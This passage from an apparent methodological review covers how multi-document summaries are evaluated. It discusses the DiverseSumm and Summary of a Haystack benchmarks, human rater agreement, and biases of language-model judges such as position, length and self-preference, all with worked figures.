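2. GPT-3.5 Turbo read several representative articles on each story and wrote 20 questions, five about central facts and fifteen about opinions or predictions.
3. The same model extracted the answers to each question from every article, and a smaller model grouped answers with the same meaning.
4. The researchers kept at most ten articles per story, favouring those with more of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then filtered out answers that made no sense or did not differ.
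5. Human annotators checked that each remaining answer addressed its question and appeared in at least one article.

A question was valid only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and the answers varied. In a trial on ten stories, only 10 of the 200 questions the model wrote from single articles were valid. Giving the model several articles raised the number to 19.

Human checkers could remove bad answers but not add missing ones. In a small test on two stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo found 64.6% of the answers it should have extracted. If it has the same chance of finding an answer in each article, and its misses are independent, an answer in three articles has a 96% chance of reaching the list, compared with 65% for an answer in only one. The list is therefore probably least complete for views that only one outlet reported, although the dataset is meant to capture differences between outlets.

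### Raters, agreement and scores

Sixteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, validated the answers and rated the summaries. All had long records of approved work and had passed three qualification rounds. In each round, candidates judged the faithfulness of four summaries of ten articles, and Huang and colleagues rejected anyone whose judgements differed too much from their own. Because the rounds focused on faithfulness, they were a weaker test of how well workers could judge coverage.

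Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.61 for faithfulness, 0.60 for coverage and 0.69 for validating the answers.

The alphas for faithfulness and coverage are nearly equal, but they correspond to much more disagreement about coverage. Averaged over the four models in the table below, raters accepted about 91% of sentences as faithful and 29% of answers as covered. If a share p of the labels is positive, two labels picked at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 16% for faithfulness and 41% for coverage. The alphas therefore imply that two raters disagreed on roughly 6% of sentences and 16% of answers. Because unfaithful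 sentences were rare, even 6% disagreement means that when one rater rejected a sentence, a second would have accepted it about 36% of the time.

| Model | Procedure | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Select sentences, then summarise | 95.63% | 36.58% |
| Vicuna-7B | Select sentences, then summarise | 78.42% | 13.36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K | Summarise all ten articles directly | 98.44% | 35.66% |
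| LongChat-7B-16K | Summarise all ten articles directly | 92.49% | 30.04% |

Every model scored far higher on faithfulness than on coverage. Comparisons between models are less certain because the two procedures differed. LongChat-7B covered more than twice as many answers as Vicuna-7B, a model of the same size, but the difference in procedure could account for much of that gap.

The prompt also affects what the coverage scores mean. It asked for a summary that "only covers the diverse and conflicting information" and leaves out whatever all the articles agree on. For the ferry story, a model that followed this prompt would write something like Summary D, which reports only the conflicting hospital figures. GPT-4's 37% therefore measures coverage of differing answers, not of the news in general. A model would also get no credit for reporting a real disagreement that was missing from the list.

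The low scores are not due to a request for brevity. Huang and colleagues revised the prompt to get longer summaries, using length as a rough substitute for coverage, and told the models not to worry about writing too much.

### Judging smaller units

Huang and colleagues based their unit-by-unit ratings on guidelines in *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). *LongEval* first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of about 150 words or more, and 73% of the papers had no human evaluation of such summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 asked raters for one judgement of the whole summary, and only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

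Krishna and colleagues compared whole-summary ratings with judgements of smaller units on 120 summaries of science fiction stories (the SQuALITY dataset) and biomedical papers (PubMed). They split each summary at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three raters judged whether each clause was faithful, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

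| Summaries | One rating for the whole summary | Share of faithful clauses |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because a rater who wrongly rejects one clause out of 20 lowers the score by 5 points, while a single step on the five-point scale for PubMed changes it by at least 20. The smaller spread therefore doesn't show that raters agree more about any given clause. The SQuALITY comparison also involved different raters, because Krishna and colleagues reused another team's whole-summary ratings. Even so, judging clauses gives more precise scores from the same number of summaries and shows where the errors are. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order on SQuALITY and on the PubMed summaries with restricted copying.

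To save work, raters can judge a random sample of the clauses. When they judged half the clauses, the ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from all the clauses at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. Krishna and colleagues found it better to give each rater a different sample.

Sampling works less well when errors are rare. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, one of them unsupported. Its true score is 0.95, but a rater who sees half the clauses will give it either 1.0 or 0.9. Even if three raters each see an independent sample, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them sees the error. Krishna and colleagues considered this problem minor because the systems they tested made many errors. It would matter more for models like those that scored above 90% for faithfulness on DiverseSumm.

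They also tested whether raters could avoid reading the full source if a program highlighted the relevant sentences. Raters checked summaries in which the researchers had planted errors. Without highlights, they were right 93% of the time and took a median of 41 seconds per clause. With highlights from the best available program, they were right 92% of the time and took 48 seconds. Highlights did save time on the first five clauses, before raters knew the story.

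Most of the five raters who answered a questionnaire said that highlights alone were not always enough. Highlights helped when a summary was correct and close to the source's wording, but raters had to search the rest of the text to reject a clause. Krishna and colleagues recommend that raters read the entire source first. With ten articles per summary, judging faithfulness this way takes a lot of reading.

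### Help from language models

Researchers have tried to reduce this work by showing raters a language model's opinion. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) introduced MSumBench, a benchmark of 2,250 English and Chinese summaries of single documents. Three raters labelled each summary sentence as faithful or not. They also compared the sentences with a list of key facts (content units with at most two or three entities). A summary's completeness, or coverage, is the share of key facts it contains.

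Raters checked 9,951 sentences for faithfulness and compared 188,800 pairs, each consisting of a key fact and a sentence. They agreed more on the key facts (alpha of 0.79) than on faithfulness (0.58). Each comparison involved only two short texts, while a faithfulness judgement could depend on any part of the document.

Raters had help from models on both tasks. For faithfulness, one copy of Llama-3.1-70B generated an argument that a sentence was supported, a second generated an argument that it was not, and a third used both arguments to suggest a label. For key facts, raters saw only one model verdict with a short reason.

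Showing raters a single model's label can lead them to agree on it even when it is wrong. Two experts relabelled 624 sentences from MSumBench and 624 from an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, whose raters had seen one model's label for each sentence. Balanced accuracy was 92.8% for the MSumBench raters and 80.1% for the UniSumEval raters. About 95% of the UniSumEval raters' mistakes matched the model's label. The MSumBench researchers conclude that these raters had accepted wrong labels without checking them, which would raise agreement while lowering accuracy. But people and models may also find the same sentences difficult, and separating the two explanations would have required a group of raters who worked without a model's help.

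The same concern applies to the alpha of 0.79 for key facts, because that task also relied on a single verdict. The experts rechecked only the faithfulness labels. Raters probably find it easier to compare two sentences, but the difference between 0.79 and 0.58 may exaggerate how much easier.

The two experts agreed less when judging lists of key facts. GPT-4o wrote the key facts under categories for each type of document, such as "counterarguments" for news, and three models voted on which to keep. The experts preferred these lists to UniSumEval's 75% of the time, but agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48).

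The results resemble those from DiverseSumm. In English, the six large language models scored between 83.5% and 89.4% for faithfulness but only between 37.1% and 54.8% for completeness. Gemma 2 27B ranked third of eight systems for faithfulness and sixth for completeness. Length explains some of the omissions, since the English summaries averaged 90 words and the lists averaged 17.6 key facts, which left about five words per fact.

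### Newer models against human writers

All the models in those studies are now old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. It used five datasets, of which only DiverseSumm has several articles per summary. For each source, three raters saw six unlabelled summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

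Across the datasets, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. Liu and colleagues also commissioned new human summaries, in case the models had seen the existing ones in training. The writers had two hours per summary and could not use AI. The table gives the human score minus the average score of the five models for 24 DiverseSumm stories.

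| Human summaries | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Original" | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Newly written | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The new summaries are better evidence than the original ones. Liu and colleagues report taking the originals from the dataset releases, but the references in DiverseSumm are questions and answers, so it is unclear where the original human summaries of its stories came from. On the other four datasets too, human summaries led by more on both informativeness and faithfulness when the new ones were used, though each comparison used only 24 sources.

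These scores can't show whether models have improved on GPT-4's 37% coverage in 2023. Raters had no list of content units, so they had to read the sources, decide which points a knowledgeable reader would consider essential, and judge whether the summary included them. Judging coverage this way requires as much reading as judging faithfulness. On DiverseSumm, raters agreed slightly less on informativeness (an alpha of 0.75) than on faithfulness (0.78), but on the other four datasets they agreed more on informativeness. These alphas aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Liu and colleagues excluded raters who diverged too far from the rest.

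A different problem with the faithfulness scale is that it tends to favour short summaries. A score of 3 describes a summary that is mostly accurate but has one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements. Two such statements would leave a summary of 20 statements 90% faithful and a summary of five 60% faithful, yet both fit the description. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' were, which may explain some of the human summaries' lead.

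Different prompts changed the two measures by different amounts. In a test on 120 sources from all five datasets, human summaries beat the models on informativeness 71% of the time and on faithfulness 68% of the time. These figures fell to 66% and 65% when the models first listed the most important claims and their evidence, and to 69% and 64% when the models instead revised a draft to correct errors and omissions. Liu and colleagues suggest that revision led models to drop uncertain content, which would improve faithfulness more than coverage.

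### When checking only the sources penalises a writer

Liu and colleagues told raters to check claims against the source first, but to consult outside references for widely accepted general knowledge. Their "faithfulness" therefore includes some factuality. They argue that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, who often add true background on purpose. For example, a science journalist may correctly explain what an enzyme is when the research paper doesn't.

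They tested this with four automatic fact-checking tools, first using only the source documents as evidence and then adding web pages. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles for general readers, the human summaries averaged 0.689 with source-only evidence and the model summaries averaged 0.741. With web evidence added, the human summaries scored higher than the models'. On DiverseSumm, the human summaries scored higher even with source-only evidence, at 0.816 compared with 0.751.

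The SciNews result shows why an evaluator has to decide in advance whether summaries may include outside information. The source-only score is correct under the definition of faithfulness used so far, because the added explanations are factual but unfaithful. But it is a poor measure of quality for SciNews, because the task called for explanations of technical terms. Source-only checking was appropriate for DiverseSumm, where the prompt forbade outside information.

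### Errors in human labels

Human labels can also be wrong even when raters and researchers agree on the definition. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two sets of faithfulness labels for summaries of single news articles, SummEval and QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

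When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. Overall, they changed 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C, or about 9%. Gemini's accuracy on that dataset rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The share of summaries labelled unfaithful also rose, from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the original raters missed real errors more often than they marked false ones. If the same is true of other datasets, human faithfulness scores may be slightly too high.

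The study's design makes the models look better, though. The reviewers never examined cases where both models agreed with the original label, so they could not find errors that the label and both models shared. Changing a label improved both models' accuracy if both had differed from it. If only one had, the change improved that model's accuracy and lowered the other's by the same amount. Changing labels therefore could not lower the models' average accuracy.

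The reviewers also saw each model's reasons and the exact words it flagged as unsupported. The UniSumEval results suggest that such help can lead people to accept a model's mistakes, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that it may have influenced the decisions. Even with the same information, the two reviewers initially disagreed on 12% of the QAGS-C cases and 17% of the SummEval cases. They used their own definitions of hallucination, so some of the changed labels may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake by the original raters.

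Some apparent errors may come from the way researchers combine ratings. In the version of SummEval that Atasoy and colleagues used, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. In QAGS-C, each sentence needs the approval of only two of the three raters. The same three opinions could therefore produce opposite labels in the two datasets.

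## Language models as judges of the two measures

Human rating is slow when every summary has ten source articles, so many evaluators prompt a language model to rate the summaries instead. The scores then depend on the model and on how the evaluators set up the task.

### Designing a judge

An LLM judge can grade one summary at a time or choose the better of two. Choosing between two may reveal differences too small to change a grade, but it doesn't show how good either summary is. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments, because ten systems form 45 pairs.

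The model can answer yes or no, or give a score on a scale. A single yes or no can't show that Summary B in the ferry example includes four of the five content units, so a scale works better there. For one content unit, such as the investigation, yes or no is usually enough.

The judge can grade a whole summary or one unit at a time. If it gives Summary B a single faithfulness grade, that grade depends on how heavily it penalises the invented death. If it checks the six claims separately, the evaluator can calculate a score of 4/6 and see which claims failed, but the judge must give six answers instead of one.

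The judge can read all the sources together, which makes the prompt long, or one by one. Reading them one by one can make a faithful summary look bad, as Wan and colleagues pointed out, unless the evaluator combines the results claim by claim.

For the DiverseSumm dataset, Huang and colleagues wrote separate prompts for the two measures. In paraphrase, the ones for grading a single summary are:

- Faithfulness: read this article and this summary. Judge whether the facts in the summary agree with the article. Explain briefly, then give a score from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).
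- Coverage: read these questions and answers and this summary. Judge how much of their information the summary contains. Explain briefly, then give a score from 1 to 10.

The paper's text describes a five-point scale, but the printed prompts use ten points. Like the human raters, the coverage judge is not given the articles.

### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on summaries by four models. They had it compare pairs of summaries, then swapped the order of each pair and asked again. A judge unaffected by order would pick the same summary both times.

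| Measure | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60.10% | 1.63% | 17.55% |
| Faithfulness | 61.94% | 1.32% | 13.27% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because GPT-4 sometimes gave a tie in only one order. The bias towards the second position was worst when the summaries were similar in quality. It appeared despite an instruction in the prompt not to let the order influence the decision. The faithfulness prompt for pairs also asked which answer better followed the user's instructions, which is different from faithfulness.

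In another test, they doubled the length of each summary by repeating its text, which changes neither its faithfulness nor its coverage. When GPT-4 graded summaries one at a time, the original got the higher faithfulness score 41.44% of the time and the doubled version 20.58%. For coverage, the figures were 53.46% and 16.33%. The doubled version sometimes won, so some of these differences must be random, but random variation alone would favour both versions equally. When GPT-4 saw the two versions side by side, it almost always called a tie.

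Huang and colleagues describe this as a preference for shorter summaries, but the test only shows that GPT-4 penalised repetition, whereas longer summaries normally add information. The side-by-side result is also weak evidence that comparing pairs removes length bias, because it is easy to see that one text is the other repeated twice.

They then compared 12 ways of judging with human ratings of the same summaries. They gave GPT-4 one article at a time to judge faithfulness, and gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K, which accepts longer prompts, all the articles at once.

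| Measure | Judge | Evidence | Text judged | Answer | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | GPT-4 | One article | Two summaries, both orders | Better, worse or tie | 0.267 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-4 | One article | One summary | Scale | 0.212 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-4 | One article | One summary | Yes or no | 0.185 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-3.5 | All articles | One summary | Scale | −0.074 |
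| Faithfulness | GPT-3.5 | All articles | One summary | Yes or no | −0.037 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-3.5 | All articles | One sentence | Scale | 0.156 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-3.5 | All articles | One sentence | Yes or no | −0.123 |
| Coverage | GPT-4 | All questions and answers | Two summaries, both orders | Better, worse or tie | 0.320 |
| Coverage | GPT-4 | All questions and answers | One summary | Scale | 0.368 |
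| Coverage | GPT-4 | All questions and answers | One summary | Yes or no | 0.226 |
| Coverage | GPT-4 | One question and answer | One summary | Scale | 0.291 |
| Coverage | GPT-4 | One question and answer | One summary | Yes or no | 0.358 |

Comparing pairs of summaries in both orders worked best for faithfulness, and grading one summary at a time on a scale against the whole list worked best for coverage. Pairwise comparison probably suited faithfulness because most of the summaries were highly faithful, so their individual grades would have been close together, and a direct comparison could show small differences. Coverage varied more and the judge had a short list to check, so a scale could serve as a rough count. Asking a yes-or-no question about each answer worked almost as well, probably because the human raters had done the same. Asking a single yes-or-no question about the whole list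 discarded most of the information.

Even the best correlations are weak. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.267 means the judge and the humans put about 63% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.368 means about 68%. Guessing would give 50%. The correlations are low partly because the humans disagree with each other. The negative results for GPT-3.5 don't show that reading all the articles together is a mistake, since the model changed along with the amount of evidence.

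Comparing two models' summaries in both orders cost about $200 on this dataset, so comparing every pair of ten models would have cost about $9,000. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the single-summary scale for faithfulness when the budget is limited. They used the cheaper protocols for their own findings on article position, question type and model size. Averaging over 245 stories reduces the effect of random errors on those findings, but any consistent bias in GPT-4 would remain.

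### Judges since then

Judges agree with people much more closely in Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and model summaries. The five models that wrote summaries for the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, each scoring and ranking the same six unlabelled summaries as the human raters. Their average tau with human raters was 0.66 to 0.74 for faithfulness and 0.72 to 0.78 for informativeness.

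These figures are averages over all five datasets, not just DiverseSumm. The task was also easier than the one in 2023, because one of the six summaries was written by a person and raters usually ranked it above the rest. A judge that agreed with the raters in putting this summary first and guessed the order of the other five would reach a tau of 0.33. All five judges did far better than that, so they must have recognised real differences between the models' summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's tau of 0.72 for faithfulness is puzzling, because it would normally mean agreement on about 86% of pairs, but the paper reports 73.4%. Ties and different ways of combining the raters' opinions may explain part of the gap.

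*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested language models as judges on summaries of legal cases, each with many court documents. The judge looks for 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date and the terms of any settlement, in a model's summary and an expert's, then compares the results. When both summaries give a single value for an item, the match scores 1 if the values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 if they differ.

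They spent 160 hours collecting human annotations of the same tasks. When GPT-5 extracted the information from a summary, it scored 72.2 out of 100 against the human extraction. The best method that worked directly from the court documents scored 46.9. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because documents contain details that an expert would leave out of a summary. Still, the difference suggests that building the list of key information from the sources is harder than checking a summary against a list.

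The best document-based method gave GPT-4.1 all the documents together but asked about each of the 26 kinds of information separately, which was more accurate than asking about them all at once. A second method read the documents in chunks and updated a list after each chunk. It scored 38.8 at best, because early mistakes stayed on the list. A third method, which let a model search the documents and read selected passages, scored 43.5 and used 36% fewer tokens than the first.

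In the same study, the judges' agreement with humans depended heavily on the type of question. When five judges compared lists of values, their matches agreed with human matches at F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85. When they rated similarity of writing style on a five-point scale, none had a kappa above 0.16 with human ratings. Style is a vaguer quality than coverage, but a vague question about coverage could lower agreement too.

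Current models seem to judge small factual questions well. In *DocScope* (2026), which tests understanding of long documents, judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels on yes-or-no questions of factual consistency, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88.

Some reported agreement between judges and human annotators is weaker than it looks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) used a judge to score coverage sentence by sentence. The judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the average of three annotators, and the annotators' scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with each other. The paper calls the judge comparable to the lower end of human agreement. But an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. A fourth annotator as consistent as the other three would be expected to correlate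 with that average at about 0.83.

Position bias also persists. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of single news articles. When the summaries were nearly equal in length and the judges could not call a tie, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary even when the article came first. GPT-4 did the same on DiverseSumm.

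Allowing ties and asking judges to reflect before choosing reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Judges also tended to choose the longer summary, which won 74% of decided pairs before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since the judges were rating overall quality and a longer summary can include more.

### When two judges disagree

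Two current judges can score the same summaries very differently. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 single-document Bangla summaries written by a small fine-tuned model.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, out of 10 | 9.64 | 7.82 |
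| Coverage, out of 10 | 6.46 | 6.26 |
| Summaries flagged as hallucinated | 0% | 25.5% |

The judges gave almost equal coverage scores on average, although they may have disagreed about individual summaries. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.2 to judge faithfulness would have concluded that the model never invented anything.

Five annotators then rated 100 summaries on which the judges agreed and 100 on which they disagreed, without seeing which judge had given which verdict. Where the judges disagreed, the annotators accepted Claude's judgement 84% of the time and GPT-5.2's 38% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so the annotators must sometimes have accepted both. Claude's scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.58 points and GPT-5.2's by 1.73. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and the results may not apply to other languages or sets of documents.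 But the results show that a recent, capable model can be far too lenient.

A judge's reported score may also leave out some of what the model has detected. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared scores from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with expert ratings of news summaries, and trained simple classifiers to predict those ratings from the models' internal activations. For consistency with the source, the classifier predictions agreed with the experts more than Qwen's own scores did (an alpha of 0.69 versus 0.53), but less than Gemma's did (0.56 versus 0.64). The classifiers had the advantage of training on 1,280 expert-rated summaries, so some of Qwen's improvement may come from learning how the experts used the scale.

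### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the judge may have written the best summary. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own text with trusted outside judgements of the same text.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate bias from quality without needing a correct score for each text. They compare how different judges treat the same model family:

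$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Here P(j,f) is the average share of comparisons that judge family j awards to answers from family f, and 3 is the number of other judge families. Qwen's judge awarded its own family 62.0% of comparisons, while the other three judges awarded that family 54.4% on average, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. A simpler calculation of how much Qwen's judge favoured its own family over the others gave 16 points, but much of that came from the quality of Qwen's answers.

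The usual remedy is to exclude each model's judgement of its own summaries. Liu and colleagues did this, then repeated the calculation with self-judgements included. The table shows how far each model's average score fell below that of the human summaries.

| Model | Faithfulness, self excluded | Faithfulness, self included | Informativeness, self excluded | Informativeness, self included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
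| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Including self-judgements moved Claude from fourth to second among the models for faithfulness and Kimi from second to fourth, but did not change the order for informativeness. Claude's own verdict was one of five, so to change the gap by 0.23 it must have been about 1.15 points more favourable to Claude than the average of the other four.

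If judges don't score their own models' summaries, each model is scored by a different panel, which can skew the comparison. Suppose one of the five judges gives every summary one point less than the others do. That judge lowers every other model's average of four scores by 0.25 but doesn't affect its own model's average. Averaging ranks instead of scores, as Liu and colleagues did for their win rates, largely avoids this problem because strict and lenient judges use the same ranks.

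Excluding judges from rating their own answers also doesn't stop them from favouring related models. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues rated its own answers, yet all four favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges may prefer text that is more predictable to them. Accounting for the probability each judge assigned to the answers reduced the family effect by 61%, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it. The study used general prompts and older models, and the size of the bias varies between settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Zarei and colleagues, however, found no overall self-preference in the one judge that also wrote summaries for their study.

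### Errors that change a ranking

Whether a judge's errors change a ranking depends on whether they affect all systems equally. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of supported claims and wrongly accepts a share b of unsupported ones. If a system's true faithfulness is F, its expected score is

$$F_{\text{judge}} = aF + b(1-F) = b + (a-b)F$$

The expected ranking is correct as long as a is greater than b and both are the same for every system, but the scores shift and the differences between systems shrink. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences. If the error rate is 12% for both kinds of claim, a is 0.88 and b is 0.12, and two systems with true scores of 0.96 and 0.92 would get about 0.85 and 0.82.

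The ranking reverses if the judge is slightly more lenient towards the weaker system, which would score 0.86 if the judge accepted 92% of its supported claims instead of 88%. Self-preference can cause this leniency, as can a preference for a length or style in which the systems differ, or a position bias if one system's summaries always come second. Randomising the order prevents position from favouring any system on average.

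A judge that accepts everything has a and b both equal to 1, so every system gets a perfect score and the systems can't be ranked. GPT-5.2 came close to this when it flagged none of the 1,000 Bangla summaries.

The same formula applies to coverage, where a is the share of included content units that the judge recognises and b is the share of missing units that it wrongly marks as included. With the 12% error rate, the judge would measure a true coverage of 0.37 as 0.40 and a true faithfulness of 0.96 as 0.85. The same error rate can therefore make a model look less faithful and more complete than it is.

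*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) provides an example from question answering. GPT-5.6-Sol scored all four models higher than human annotators did, by amounts ranging from 0.92 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.01 for itself. The models' order didn't change, because the human annotators had already scored GPT-5.6-Sol 1.54 points above Claude. If they had scored Claude one point higher than GPT-5.6-Sol instead, the same increases would have put GPT-5.6-Sol ahead.

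A language model can rank systems well even if its scores for single summaries are unreliable, provided that its errors don't consistently favour one system. Random errors matter less when an evaluator averages over many summaries. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a language model scored press releases that summarised German court rulings, and its average scores for ten system configurations agreed with human rankings at a tau of 0.82.

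## Tests built from planted facts

A coverage score needs a list of key information, and drawing one up from long documents is slow and can introduce errors. Researchers can avoid this by writing the list first, then having a language model generate documents that contain the facts on it. For the ferry story, they might plan ten articles and put the loss of steering in articles 2, 5 and 9. A good summary should then include the loss of steering and cite those three articles for it. As long as the model followed the plan, researchers know this without reading the articles.

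Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, used this method for collections of about 100 documents. All four researchers had worked on DiverseSumm, where the best automatic coverage score had a correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings. They generated each collection, or haystack, as follows:

1. They choose a topic, such as three students discussing an exam, and have a model divide it into distinct subtopics, such as managing stress.
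2. For each subtopic, the model writes several "insights". These are content units that should each mention a number, a date or a name.
3. For each document, a program picks insights at random from several subtopics, and the model writes about 750 words that include them all. Every insight goes into at least five documents.
4. A model checks that each document contains its insights and rewrites it if any are missing. For news, it also removes insights that belong in other documents.
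5. Each subtopic becomes a query, such as what the students say about managing stress.

This produced five haystacks of news articles and five of conversations, averaging 93,000 tokens each. Each haystack has about nine subtopics, with six or seven insights per subtopic, for a total of 92 summarisation tasks.

The summariser answers a query in bullet points and cites the source documents for each one. The prompt gives the number of bullet points, which equals the number of insights for that subtopic. A system therefore can't raise its coverage by listing more points, though it can still write longer ones (the averages ranged from 26 to 38 words). This also means the prompt includes the number of insights to find, which a real user wouldn't know.

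### Scoring coverage and citations

For each insight i, a judge decides whether a bullet point covers it fully (c<sub>i</sub> = 100), partly (50) or not at all (0). If a bullet point covers the insight, a program compares the documents it cites with those that contain the insight. Precision P<sub>i</sub> is the share of cited documents that contain it, and recall R<sub>i</sub> is the share of documents containing it that the bullet point cites. With n insights, of which the summary covers the set K at least partly, the scores are:

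$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \qquad F_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

$$\text{citation} = \frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} F_i \qquad \text{joint} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i F_i$$

In the joint score, F<sub>i</sub> is 0 for an insight that the summary misses. The published example has three insights about exam stress:

| Insight | Documents that contain it | Documents cited | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F |
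|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | 79, 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 15 minutes with the meditation app Calm each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 10 minutes of deep breathing each night | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | no matching bullet point | 0 | – | – | – |

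The summary gets half marks for the second insight because it names the app but leaves out the 15 minutes each morning. Its coverage is (100 + 50 + 0)/3 = 50, and its citation score is (29 + 73)/2 = 51. The joint score is (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0)/3 = 21.8.

The summary also has a third bullet point, about keeping a structured schedule, which matches none of the insights. It doesn't affect any of the scores, and wouldn't even if the model had invented it. *Summary of a Haystack* therefore measures coverage and citation but not faithfulness. The citation score can't be used to measure faithfulness, because it also penalises incomplete citing. A bullet point that cites only one of the five correct documents has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so F is only 0.33 even though the cited document fully supports it.

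### Human agreement, judges and the 2024 scores

Two of the researchers and two professional annotators independently judged 240 insights in 35 summaries. Their coverage judgements had an average correlation of 0.77. When they agreed that a summary covered an insight, they chose the same bullet point 95% of the time. The professionals then annotated 200 more summaries, which Laban and colleagues used to test LLM judges.

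| Judge | Correlation with human coverage judgements | Same bullet point chosen | Cost for 200 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.770 | 95.0% | $325 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.751 | 89.3% | $15.10 |
| GPT-4o, nine examples in the prompt | 0.719 | 89.2% | $26.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.716 | 88.9% | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | 87.9% | $23.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 87.7% | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.495 | 86.7% | $1.30 |

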